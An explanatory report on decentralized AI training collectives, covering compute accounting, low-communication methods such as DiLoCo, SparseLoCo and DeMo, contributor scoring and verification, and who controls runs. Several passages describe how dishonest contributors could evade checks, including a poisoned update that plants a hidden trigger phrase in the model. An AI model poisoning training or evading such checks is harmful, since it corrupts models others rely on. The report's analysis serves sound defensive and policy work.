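# Open decentralized AI training collectives: scale, control and responsibility

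## What an open training collective is

An open training collective is a group of independent contributors who pool their GPUs, the chips on which most modern AI runs, to train a single AI model. Some contributors are firms with spare servers, and others are individuals with one graphics card at home. They connect over the ordinary internet, and some projects pay them in crypto tokens. The best-known examples are the INTELLECT models of the company Prime Intellect, the Psyche network of Nous Research, the model that Covenant AI trained on the Bittensor blockchain, and the runs of Pluralis Research. People who write rules for AI have mostly pictured one company training a model in a data center it owns or rents. Collectives raise the question of how such rules could work when the hardware belongs to many independent contributors.

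### Training a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training begins with random parameters. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how poorly the model predicted each next token, and calculates for every parameter which way a small change would improve the predictions, and by how much. This list of corrections is the gradient. The computer uses it to adjust all the parameters slightly, then repeats the process with the next batch, perhaps several hundred thousand times for a large model. Most of the work is multiplying big tables of numbers, which suits GPUs because they do thousands of multiplications at once. Training produces a file of parameters, and anyone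 who has the file and enough hardware can run the model.

The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP spent on training a model. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The factor of six is the sum of about two FLOP per parameter to run a token forward through the model, one multiplication and one addition, and about four to work backward to get the gradient. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which had 10 billion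 parameters and 1 trillion training tokens and took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The formula leaves out some smaller operations, and for models that activate only some of their parameters on each token, N counts only the active ones. FLOP measures total computation and FLOP per second measures speed, so a slow network can reach the same total as a fast one by running longer.

### Why training has stayed in one building

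No single GPU could train a large model in a reasonable time, so developers spread the work over thousands. In the most common arrangement, data parallelism, many copies of the model each process different text and then average their gradients, so that all copies make the same update. The gradient contains one number for each parameter, and the copies have to exchange it at every step. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Pluralis's largest run, estimates that one such exchange takes tens of minutes over a home connection for a model with billions of parameters, while a data center finishes the whole step in under a second. Epoch AI estimates that for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, naive data parallelism would need about 5,000 years at 60 megabits per second, a typical household upload speed.

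Data centers solve this with special cabling that moves tens to hundreds of gigabytes per second between GPUs. They also have to handle hardware failures, because the copies work in lockstep and one failed chip stalls all the rest. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 GPUs, and according to Avraham and colleagues, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta controlled the machines, so it could keep spares ready and restart from the last saved copy. A run on strangers' computers lacks that control, since an owner may want the graphics card back. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), the report on Covenant AI's model, attributes the industry's "costly, tightly-coupled hardware buildouts" to the need to communicate at every step, and concludes that the largest scales remain limited to organizations that can pay for them.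 Collectives became possible when researchers found ways for the copies to communicate far less often and in compressed form.

### Why AI rules lean on compute

A government that wants to regulate powerful models before their release needs something it can measure early. Training compute works well because a developer can calculate it from N and D before the run starts, and because more compute has roughly meant more capable models. Several laws and proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which duties such as testing or reporting apply.

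The hardware is also easy to spot. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the power demand of the largest runs of the time well above 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. Few firms can build on that scale, so a regulator who finds the cluster can usually identify the firm. Regulators can therefore place the duties on a named developer, who must file the report and can halt the run on request. Epoch AI observes that this approach works as long as it makes economic sense only for a handful of the biggest companies to train the strongest models. That condition still holds at the top of the field. The Decentralization Research Center, which studies alternatives to concentrated AI and would have reason to report otherwise, found in October 2026 that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training "remain concentrated".

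Regulating by compute settles both which training runs deserve attention and who must answer for them. In a collective, the first question can be answered without the second. Pluralis and Nous Research show their runs on live public dashboards, and anyone who knows the number of parameters and tokens can multiply them to estimate the compute. But nobody owns the cluster, so finding it does not identify who is responsible.

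### Distributed and decentralized training

Researchers and journalists often use "distributed" and "decentralized" as synonyms, and Kryś and colleagues wrote their paper partly to stop policymakers from doing so. They reserve distributed training for runs that span several distant sites under one coordinating organization. A large company does this when no single place can supply enough electricity. Decentralized training, in their definition, draws on computers that a community provides, and no central entity coordinates it. Both rest on the same communication-saving algorithms. They then sort training runs by the number of parties who contribute and the number of places where the computers stand:

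| | Computers in one location | Computers in many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralized: xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| Many parties | Multi-party centralized: no known example | Decentralized: Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 |

The empty case would be one in which several owners put their hardware into the same building.

The scheme is useful, but it does not quite match the accompanying definition. The definition depends on whether anybody coordinates the run, whereas the table is based on who supplies the computers, and a run can have many suppliers and one coordinator. INTELLECT-1, for example, used machines from many contributors on several continents, but Lidin and colleagues classify it as a run that only approved participants could join, so someone had to approve them. Kryś and colleagues recognize this gap. They distinguish algorithmic centralization,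 where all copies of the model synchronize through one server, from operational centralization, where an organization assigns work to each GPU and monitors the result, so a project can remove the central server and keep the organization. They concede that no training protocol had become fully decentralized by mid-2025, when they wrote. Strictly, decentralized training has no coordinating organization, but the projects themselves tend to use the term for any training in which many parties contribute computers.

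### The main projects

Volunteers were lending computers to science long before anyone trained a language model this way. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues. Its machines could work on separate pieces of the problem for hours without communicating, which ordinary model training does not allow. Startups with venture capital run most of the newer projects, partly for commercial reasons and partly to break the hold of a few large firms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called decentralized training a "political technology" for that reason, as the German crypto news site BTC-ECHO reported in *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*.

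Johannes Hagemann and Vincent Weisser founded Prime Intellect, which set out to gather surplus computing power from around the world for open-source models (Rowe, *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*, 2024). It used outside contributors for INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 but trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralized setting. The company now also runs a cloud platform on which customers adapt existing models, and in July 2026 it raised $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform*, 2026).

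Nous Research, founded in 2023, has a chief executive, Jeffrey Quesnelle, and conventional investors, who are listed in The Block's *Paradigm leads $50 million Series A round for decentralized AI project*. Its Psyche network coordinates training through a smart contract, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain, in this case Solana. Psyche's first training run was for Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model. In October 2026, Cadena 3's *Nous Research alcanza una valoración de $1.5 mil millones* reported a further funding round of $90 million.

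Bittensor is a blockchain that pays its participants in tokens for AI-related work. It is divided into subnets, which are separate task markets with their own owners, rewards and validators. Validators score what other participants contribute. BTC-ECHO counted 128 subnets at the end of 2025, twice as many as a year before. Covenant AI used one of them, Subnet 3, to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, then left Bittensor in April 2026 in a dispute over who really controlled the network. Model training continues on other subnets, including Chutes and IOTA, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026).

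Pluralis Research splits the model itself, so that each contributor holds only some of its layers and passes intermediate results on. A home graphics card can therefore help train a model far too large for its memory. In the Pluralis-8B run, 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days.

### Three meanings of "open"

All these projects call themselves open, but the word may mean that anyone can download the finished weights, that anyone can contribute GPUs, or that anyone can share in decisions about the model. A project can grant one of these permissions without the others.

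A developer can publish a model's weights without opening its training to outside contributors, as Meta did with Llama 2, which it trained in its own clusters. Collectives differ in whom they allow to contribute. A whitelisted run admits only approved contributors, while a permissionless run admits anyone who meets the technical requirements. Psyche began with screened contributors on its test network and promised open access later, according to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*. Covenant-72B was permissionless from the start, but each peer (one contributor's machine or group of machines) was expected to provide at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which very few individuals own.

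Contributors may also help build a model whose full weights they cannot obtain. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way for a group to train and use a model together without anyone ever assembling the complete weights. Avraham and colleagues present this as a business model, because the value of the trained model stays with the network that made it. They write that no single party held the full weights in the Pluralis-8B run. That was true of the contributors, who each had one slice, but it is harder to believe of Pluralis. The company's own machines did the averaging within each slice and saved the checkpoints, so it could very probably have assembled the whole model.

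Neither open contribution nor open weights gives a contributor any say in what the group trains. Covenant-72B had both, with its weights under a permissive Apache license, but its developers chose the architecture and the data and adjusted the training settings when progress stalled. Nous Research picked the size, design and datasets for Consilience, and explained these choices in *Democratizing AI*, the same post in which it looked forward to models "that aren't controlled by any single entity". The usual proposal for sharing decisions is a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), whose members vote with tokens and whose rules run as code on a blockchain. A DAO could also govern a model that has secret weights and runs on rented GPUs.

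### The missing operator

For regulatory purposes, an operator is a person or organization that can start, steer and stop a training run and that an authority can hold accountable for it. The fear about collectives is that they have no operator. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network, in which machines coordinate directly with each other, could train and run models "with no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Some projects advertise themselves in similar terms. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research wrote that its runs proceed under smart contracts "with no human intermediary", but it also announced there which models Psyche would train next.

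The Pluralis report has the same tension. Avraham and colleagues first state that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster, but later write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Both statements can be true, because Pluralis did not own most of the GPUs but could have ended the run by switching off its own. The second statement matters more for responsibility. Whether a collective has an operator therefore depends less on how many people lent their computers than on who chose the model, admitted the contributors and could change the software during the run, and on whether the run would have continued without them.

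## How a run combines and checks computers owned by strangers

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the usual way of training a large model. Epoch AI estimated that training a 671-billion-parameter model over a 60-megabit line would take about 5,000 years. It assumed 14.8 trillion training tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. For each update, a participant sends its gradient and receives the combined one. At 32 bits per parameter, that is 43 trillion bits, which take about eight days to transfer. Faster GPUs would not help, because nearly all of this time is spent waiting for data. On the same line, a model that has to synchronize within ten minutes can have only about 600 million parameters.

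Collectives get around this by exchanging updates less often and making each update much smaller. A run that admits strangers also has to deal with contributors who disappear, copy each other's work or send numbers that damage the model, and the projects handle these problems in quite different ways.

### Training apart and averaging rarely

Several of the large runs build on DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. All participants start with identical copies of the model. Each one trains its copy on its own share of the text for many steps, say 100, without contacting the others. It then subtracts its final parameters from its starting ones to get a pseudo-gradient, which the group treats as one very large gradient. The participants average their pseudo-gradients, use the average to update the shared starting copy,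 and begin the next round from the updated copy.

With 100 local steps in a round, the traffic falls a hundredfold. But the copies drift apart while they train alone, so averaging them does not give quite the same result as training one model on all the text. According to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss of quality with up to 500 local steps, but the loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI estimates, by naive extrapolation, that 10,000 participants would need six times the FLOP of a centralized run to reach the same quality.

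Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, its 10-billion-parameter model. Each machine had eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, between exchanges (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). The team also rounded each number in the pseudo-gradient from 32 bits to 8, and the two measures together cut traffic by a factor of 400. Synchronizing took a median of 103 seconds with all the machines in the United States and 469 seconds when they spanned North America, Europe and Asia. Lidin and colleagues, who compare Covenant-72B with INTELLECT-1, put the average synchronization time at 8.3 minutes with about 14 machines, which meant the GPUs were computing roughly 82 percent of the time.

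Much of the engineering went into handling machines that joined or left during the run. Every machine sent a signal every two seconds, and the software dropped any that sent none for six seconds. When a new machine joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it copied the current model from one of them. The run survived most departures, but when four of twelve machines dropped out together, the team went back to a saved checkpoint. These measures dealt with hardware failures, while Prime Intellect relied on vetting contributors beforehand to guard against cheating.

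### One round of Covenant-72B

Covenant AI wanted to do without vetting, and to train a model seven times as large. Each round began with every peer holding the same parameters, θ. The peer then trained alone for 30 steps, each on 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 12 million tokens in all, and ended with its own version of the parameters, θᵣ, where r stands for the peer. Next came SparseLoCo, a compression method that members of the same team had developed. Lidin and colleagues write it as three equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

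Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

Δ̂ᵣ = Q(Top-k(β·eᵣ + Δᵣ))

eᵣ′ = β·eᵣ + Δᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ

Here Δᵣ is the pseudo-gradient, as in DiLoCo, and Δ̂ᵣ is the compressed version that the peer sends. The error feedback eᵣ accumulates what the peer left out in earlier rounds, and eᵣ′ is its updated value for the next round.

To compress, the peer adds its stored leftovers to the new pseudo-gradient and cuts the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers. Top-k keeps only the 64 largest numbers in each block. Q rounds each of these to 2 bits, which leaves four possible values. Each number also needs 12 bits to record its position in the block, so that recipients know where it belongs. A block therefore shrinks from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896 bits, which gives the report's compression of "more than 146×".

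Leaving out 63 of every 64 numbers would wreck the training if the peer forgot them, so it stores them. If local training pushes one parameter by 0.3 in the same direction every round, too little to get into the top 64, the stored value grows. With β set to 0.95, as in this run, it is 0.3 after one round, 0.585 after two and about 0.86 after three. It keeps growing until the peer sends it, so small but persistent corrections still arrive, though late.

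The peer uploads the compressed update to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a cloud company. It has already posted the storage's location and a key for reading from it on the Bittensor blockchain. A validator scores the submissions and selects at most 20. All peers then download the selected updates, average them and subtract the average from θ. Since they all do the same calculation on the same files, they finish the round with the same new model, and no central machine has to send it out. Because the files go through storage, the peers also don't have to connect to each other directly, which home and office firewalls often prevent.

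In a typical round the peers trained for 20 minutes and spent 70 seconds on everything else, so their GPUs were computing about 94.5 percent of the time. Lidin and colleagues also report that each node had at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. Compression shrinks an update of 72 billion 32-bit numbers from 288 gigabytes to about 2, but uploading that at 110 megabits per second would still take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other peers at 500 would take about ten. Either the peers had much faster connections or the limits apply to each of a peer's eight GPUs. In either case, a typical home connection would have been too slow.

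### What it takes to join

In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every peer trains a complete copy of the model. Covenant-72B's parameters take up 288 gigabytes at full precision, not counting the gradients and the optimizer's records, while a high-end gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. This is why each peer was expected to bring at least eight B200 data center GPUs.

Participants did not have to meet that minimum to join. *Checkpoint-One*, a progress note Covenant AI published during the run, invited anyone in the world to take part without approval and said that participants needed eight B200s or the equivalent "to be competitive". Someone with a weaker machine could register and submit updates, but would process less text in the 20 minutes, score badly and earn little or nothing. The run was open in that nobody could turn an applicant away, but in practice participants had to be able to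 buy or rent a data center server. That probably meant hosting firms, crypto miners with suitable hardware and people willing to rent a machine in the hope of earning tokens worth more than the rent.

This openness also means the organizers may not know who is taking part. The blockchain lists peers by number, and a number can pass from one owner to another. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct peers over the run and describe this as a lower bound on the number of participants.

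### How the Gauntlet scores a contribution

Since Covenant AI did not choose its contributors, it had to judge them by what they sent. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes its scoring system, the Gauntlet, as used in an earlier run for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The Gauntlet tests whether a peer's update improves the model, whatever the peer did to produce it. The team rejected another way to catch cheats, repeating part of each peer's work and comparing the results, because it would punish peers for improving on the script, such as by training on more text.

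The validator takes the current model and measures its loss, the average error in predicting the next token, on a random sample of the training data. Then it applies one peer's update, scaled down, and measures again:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β·Δ, D)

L is the loss, D is the sample, Δ is the peer's update and β is a small step size, unrelated to the β in SparseLoCo. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the peer's score is 0.004. A harmful update gets a negative score. The validator takes a smaller step than training does because a single peer's update is noisier than the average of many. A large step would often make a good update look bad.

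These scores vary from one round to the next, and testing every peer every time would take too much computation. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validators could test five peers in each round. They therefore ranked the five by score and fed only the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A peer's rating rises when it beats others and falls when it loses, so peers who never appear in the same test can still be compared. In simulations, the rating of a peer that trained on twice the usual amount of text soon rose above the rest, and the rating of a peer that had fallen three steps behind soon dropped.

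A peer could still copy another peer's good update, or register several times and submit the same update from each account. To prevent this, the validator assigns each peer its own text for the round and checks whether the peer's update improves the model more on that text than on random text. A model gets slightly better at text it has just trained on, so an honest peer usually passes, while a copier passes only about half the time. The validator records +1 for each pass and −1 for each failure, then multiplies the running average by the peer's rating, so a copier's final score is near zero however good the stolen update is.

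The validator checks many more peers with tests that need less computation. It checks that each update arrived within the time window and has the right format. Peers also send two values from each of the model's parameter tables, which the validator can use to estimate how many steps a peer's copy has drifted from the validator's. Each failure multiplies the running average by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to less than a quarter of its value.

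A bad update, such as one with numbers a million times too large, could still do damage before its sender's score fell. Covenant-72B scaled every update relative to that round's median update size so that no single peer could dominate the average. The earlier run scaled all updates to the same size, which the team reports greatly reduced the effect of faulty and hostile peers.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that a peer could still misbehave in ways the scores don't detect. The validator measures only the loss on samples of the training data. An update that left this loss almost unchanged but taught the model a hidden reaction to a rare phrase would probably pass, although averaging it with up to 19 honest updates would weaken it. They also acknowledge that all traffic goes through Cloudflare, so the run is only as reliable as that provider.

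The Gauntlet also does not measure how much work each peer has done. Peers send only their updates and are free to speed up their code or use better hardware, so Covenant AI has to estimate the number of training tokens from the number of active peers and the settings of the standard script. When it notices that peers have become faster, it shortens the time window to make the estimate accurate again. For the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the team could say only that the total was between 100 and 200 billion tokens. Estimates of a collective's training compute based on its token count can therefore be uncertain by up to a factor of two.

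### How tokens pay for the work

The same scores determine how much of Bittensor's token, TAO, each peer receives. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an outside analysis of the network, put TAO's market value at about $2.12 billion. Participants who do the training on Bittensor are called miners.

After each round of scoring, the validator subtracts the lowest score from every peer's score, squares the results and divides each square by their total, so that the shares add up to one. It posts the shares on the blockchain, and the protocol pays each peer accordingly. Squaring favors a few strong peers over many weak ones. If a peer's score were proportional to its number of GPUs, one peer with ten GPUs would get a squared score of 100, while ten peers with one GPU each would get 10 in total. The team chose squaring to make peers compete harder and to encourage people to put all their GPUs behind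 a single peer, but it also pushes hobbyists out.

Validators must stake tokens, which they can lose if they act dishonestly, and a consensus procedure combines the judgments of several validators into one result. The early implementation, however, relied heavily on the validator with the largest stake, which supplied both the list of selected peers and the checkpoints from which late-joining peers start. During the Covenant-72B run, a validator sometimes ran out of memory because the model was so large, which left peers out of sync.

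Payment seems to change what contributors do. In the first half of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the model learned faster per round than a centralized baseline with the same number of workers and the standard amount of text. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that peers were processing more text or tuning their settings to win. It may also show a weakness in the Gauntlet, which pays for an immediate drop in the loss, because the settings that achieve this are not always best for the finished model. The model and the baseline finished with nearly identical benchmark scores.

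Participants respond to badly designed rewards just as readily. On Subnet 9, another training market on Bittensor, each miner used to train a complete model, and the miner with the best one received the whole reward. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, write that this encouraged people to hoard their models when the network needed them to share. They proposed having all miners train a single model together instead.

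Covenant AI kept more peers active than it could use. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates were added to the model. The surplus meant that another peer could step in quickly when one dropped out, but also that some people ran expensive servers for rounds in which their work went unused.

### INTELLECT-2: outside workers and a trusted core

Prime Intellect admitted strangers to the training of its second model, INTELLECT-2, by giving them a different job. The run started from QwQ-32B, a finished open model with 32 billion parameters, and improved it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems, with a reward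 of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a penalty for straying from a requested length.

Writing the attempts takes most of the computing but hardly any communication, because two computers can work on different problems without exchanging anything. Outside contributors wrote the attempts, and Prime Intellect's own trusted cluster collected them, trained on them and sent out new parameters. Sending the 62-gigabyte file to all the workers took 14 minutes on average. Meanwhile, the workers kept writing with parameters that were two steps old, since tests on a smaller model had shown no harm from delays of up to four steps. Over the whole run, the outside workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trusted cluster. These workers could use consumer graphics cards, and Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines.

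The arrangement limits the harm a stranger can do, because workers send only text and a score for it, and the trusted cluster computes the model update itself. A dishonest worker can still save money by running a smaller or cruder model and claiming payment for the real one.

Prime Intellect's main defense against this is TOPLOC, a method described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). While a worker generates text, its software records the 128 largest numbers in the model's final internal layer once every 32 tokens and condenses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the numbers. Checking can be up to a hundred times faster than generating the text, because the validator can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time. The largest numbers hardly change from one type of GPU to another, so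 small hardware differences don't affect the check. In the team's experiments, TOPLOC caught every case where someone had swapped the model, lowered its numerical precision from 32 to 16 bits or added a hidden instruction to the prompt, and it raised no false alarms.

The INTELLECT-2 team added further checks. A formula based on the worker's address selects the problems, so workers cannot pick the easy ones. Each answer must end properly, which stops workers from cutting their text short. If any file fails, the worker is removed from the pool and "slashed", meaning it forfeits tokens. Validators test only a random part of each worker's submissions, and since workers cannot tell which part, they have a reason to be honest throughout.

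Ong and colleagues report that their method, TOPLOC, does not detect a worker that writes the text with a small model and uses the full model only to produce the fingerprints. To catch this, Jaghouar and colleagues check how likely the full model would have been to choose each word, because text from another model contains many words that the full model would rarely choose. TOPLOC also has trouble distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic when the machines differ, and it is unlikely to detect a slight retraining of the model or a very small change to the prompt.

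The marks appear to be less well checked. In INTELLECT-2, workers ran the programs the model had written and reported whether they passed. The listed checks confirm that a reported mark is within the permitted range, but none reruns the program. A worker that reported failures as successes would apparently have gone unnoticed, and the model would have learned from wrong answers.

Anyone with a suitable GPU could contribute to INTELLECT-2, but the orchestrator, which hands out tasks, and the discovery service, which the orchestrator uses to find new workers, were centralized. Jaghouar and colleagues called both potential single points of failure and planned to replace them with a peer-to-peer system.

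### Psyche: a blockchain coordinator and constant small messages

A smart contract like the one that coordinates Nous Research's Psyche network can keep a public list of participants and a timetable that nobody can secretly change. It cannot test whether an update improves a 40-billion-parameter model, because many machines have to repeat every calculation on a blockchain, which would make so large a test far too expensive. The test has to run on someone's GPUs, and the contract can only record the result. This limitation mattered less for the Consilience run than it would have for Covenant-72B, because Nous Research had screened Consilience's participants.

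Psyche saves bandwidth with an optimizer called DeMo. Its participants communicate after every step, rather than at long intervals as in DiLoCo, but send very little each time. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) builds on momentum, a running average of past gradients that most optimizers already keep. Each GPU maintains its own momentum and divides it into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers. It applies a discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG images, to each block, which concentrates most of the information in a few numbers. The GPU sends the largest few and subtracts what it has sent from its momentum, so the remainder builds up until it is large enough to send. In effect, the momentum serves the same purpose as SparseLoCo's error feedback without needing extra memory.

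Peng and colleagues tested this on models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters, with 64 H100 GPUs and 100 billion training tokens. The smaller model sent 7.5 megabytes per step, 85 times less than the 637 sent in ordinary training, with no loss of accuracy. The larger one sent 55 megabytes instead of 2,417. Consilience is more than thirty times as large as the larger test model. If traffic grows in proportion to model size, each GPU would send almost a gigabyte per step, even at a setting that halves the 55 megabytes. That would take about two minutes on a 60-megabit line. Very frequent communication still needs good connections, unless compression goes further than in these tests.

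DeMo alone cannot detect a dishonest participant. Its last operation keeps only the direction of each combined change, up or down, which limits how far one step can move the model. But a participant that multiplies its numbers by a large factor can still determine that direction. Covenant AI's team ran into this problem using DeMo for its 1.2-billion-parameter run, and solved it by scaling all updates to equal size before combining them. Screening participants in advance makes such an attack less likely, but a vetted machine can still malfunction or be taken over by an attacker.

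### Splitting the model so that nobody holds all of it

All the designs described so far require at least some participants to hold the complete model. Pluralis divides the model by layers. The first machine takes in the text, runs it through its own layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the machine that holds the next layers. The last machine calculates the loss, and the corrections travel back along the same chain.

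The machines have to communicate in both directions at every step, which is difficult over the internet. Epoch AI gives two reasons why it can work. First, communication becomes a smaller share of the work as a model gets wider, meaning that it uses more numbers to represent each token. Each doubling of the width quadruples the computing but only doubles the activations that the machines send. Second, Pluralis restricts the activations to a small set of patterns, so the machines can compress them up to a hundredfold.

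Splitting a model among machines makes it harder to find out who did bad work. The Gauntlet can apply one peer's update and test whether it helps, because every update covers the whole model. In a chain, an error in one slice spoils the input of every later slice and the corrections that come back. IOTA, which also divides its model among miners and mainly aims to reward each of them fairly, has the same problem. Quinque and colleagues note that the miners' contributions depend on one another along the chain. A poor result at the end therefore gives little indication of which machine caused it.

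*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes removing the chain during training. In BlockTrain, developed at the company Spheroid Labs, each block of layers learns by itself to restore the correct answer from a blurred version, with a different amount of blur for each block. A worker can then train its block without waiting for a neighbor, and the blocks work together only when somebody uses the model. In a small test on Wikipedia text, BlockTrain reached a loss of 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for an ordinary model trained as a whole. The developers ran these tests themselves, mostly on a single machine or with simulated delays, and on models far smaller than those of the other projects.

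In BlockTrain's simulations, the coordinator averages the updates that arrive before a deadline. The model did as well with 86 percent of the updates on time as with all of them, but it became clearly worse below roughly 60 percent. The coordinator checks only whether updates arrive in time, so BlockTrain would also need to check their quality before anyone could safely open it to strangers.

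## Who controls a run in practice

An operator who pools other people's GPUs does not need to own the hardware, but somebody still has to write the software, choose the model and the data, and start the training. Somebody also has to admit or score the contributors, store the updates and the finished weights, and keep the blockchain running if the project uses one. A collective could in principle spread all these jobs among its members, but the best-known runs have spread only some of them.

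### Who does what

The table shows who did each job in five runs. A dash means that no one is known to have done the job, in some cases because the run went without it.

| | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization behind the run | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Pluralis Research |
| Writing the code | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI; Jacob Steeves of Bittensor co-wrote the scoring paper | Pluralis |
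| Choosing model and data, starting the run | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect, from the finished model QwQ-32B | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Admitting contributors | Prime Intellect | Open to any suitable GPU; Prime Intellect's server assigned the work | Nous Research | Open to all | Automatic gatekeeper program |
| Scoring or checking work | — | Validators, with Prime Intellect's checks | — | Validators, with Covenant AI's Gauntlet | Gatekeeper program checks software |
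| Running the blockchain | — | — | Solana network | Foundations behind Bittensor | — |
| Hosting updates and weights | Hugging Face (weights) | Prime Intellect (weights during the run) | Hugging Face (weights) | Contributors' Cloudflare accounts (updates), Hugging Face (weights) | Pluralis (checkpoints) |
| Paying contributors | — | Prime Intellect's protocol could take tokens from cheats | — | Bittensor protocol, in new tokens | — |
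| Supplying GPUs | Up to 14 approved machines | Over 800 outside machines, plus Prime Intellect's cluster | Screened contributors | At least 70 peers | 330 contributor machines, plus some of Pluralis's own |

In every column, one organization wrote most of the software, chose the model and the data, and started the training. The projects let outsiders supply GPUs and, in some runs, join without being vetted. Prime Intellect stopped vetting contributors for INTELLECT-2 but kept control of the central infrastructure.

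The organizations are mostly conventional companies with known founders. For Consilience, Nous Research built the Psyche network and chose the model, but Lidin and colleagues credit a separate Psyche Foundation with publishing the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It is unclear whether the foundation makes its own decisions. Sam Dare founded Covenant AI and is one of the nine people who signed the Covenant-72B report. Two of the others work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

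Pluralis has the most complex arrangement. Its system, Agora, has no central computer that holds the whole model or drives the training, which Avraham and colleagues list among their design requirements. But a single program called the Authorizer controls entry. It verifies a newcomer's software, assigns the machine to whichever part of the model has too few workers, and limits how quickly new machines join, because those arriving with outdated parameters can disrupt the others. Contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days.

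Pluralis can fairly call the run permissionless, since the check is automatic and nobody has to approve participants. Whoever runs the Authorizer could still change the entry conditions or stop admitting people. That was presumably Pluralis, which also hosted the run's other supporting services. Avraham and colleagues write that a group could train a model without any of these services, and they have published the code, so others could start a run without asking Pluralis. But contributors to Pluralis-8B had no such alternative within that run.

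### Covenant-72B was open to join, and its makers steered it

Of the five runs, Covenant-72B came closest to having no gatekeeper. But Lidin and colleagues still made some decisions themselves, which they describe in more detail than most projects do.

The team chose an 80-layer design in the style of Meta's Llama 3. For the main phase, it selected about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text from the DCLM collection. The final phase used 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality material, which mixed instructions, synthetic web text, code and mathematics, with a quarter of ordinary web text so that the model would not forget what it had learned. The team converted the text into tokens in advance and put it in online storage, and peers downloaded their portions from there. A peer that trained on something else risked a negative score from the Gauntlet.

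The team also capped the number of contributors at 20 a round. Anyone could submit an update, but contributors had no right to have their updates used.

The clearest evidence of steering is two changes the team made in the middle of the run, both to the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. The team had planned to raise the rate for 1,500 steps and then lower it slowly to a tenth of its peak. Around step 80,000, the team saw that too few peers were taking part to reach the token target on that schedule, so they held the rate flat for 13,500 steps (450 rounds), or almost a week at the run's normal pace. When the loss stopped improving around step 110,000, they lowered the outer learning rate, the fraction of the averaged update that every peer applies at the end of a round, from 1 to 0.65.

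In practice, a contributor who disagreed with that cut could only leave or try to persuade the team. For example, if the averaged update called for moving a parameter by 0.010, peers using the new setting would move it by 0.0065. A peer that kept the old setting would move it by the full 0.010 and have a different model from everyone else's after a single round. The Gauntlet would detect the drift and lower that peer's score, which would reduce its pay.

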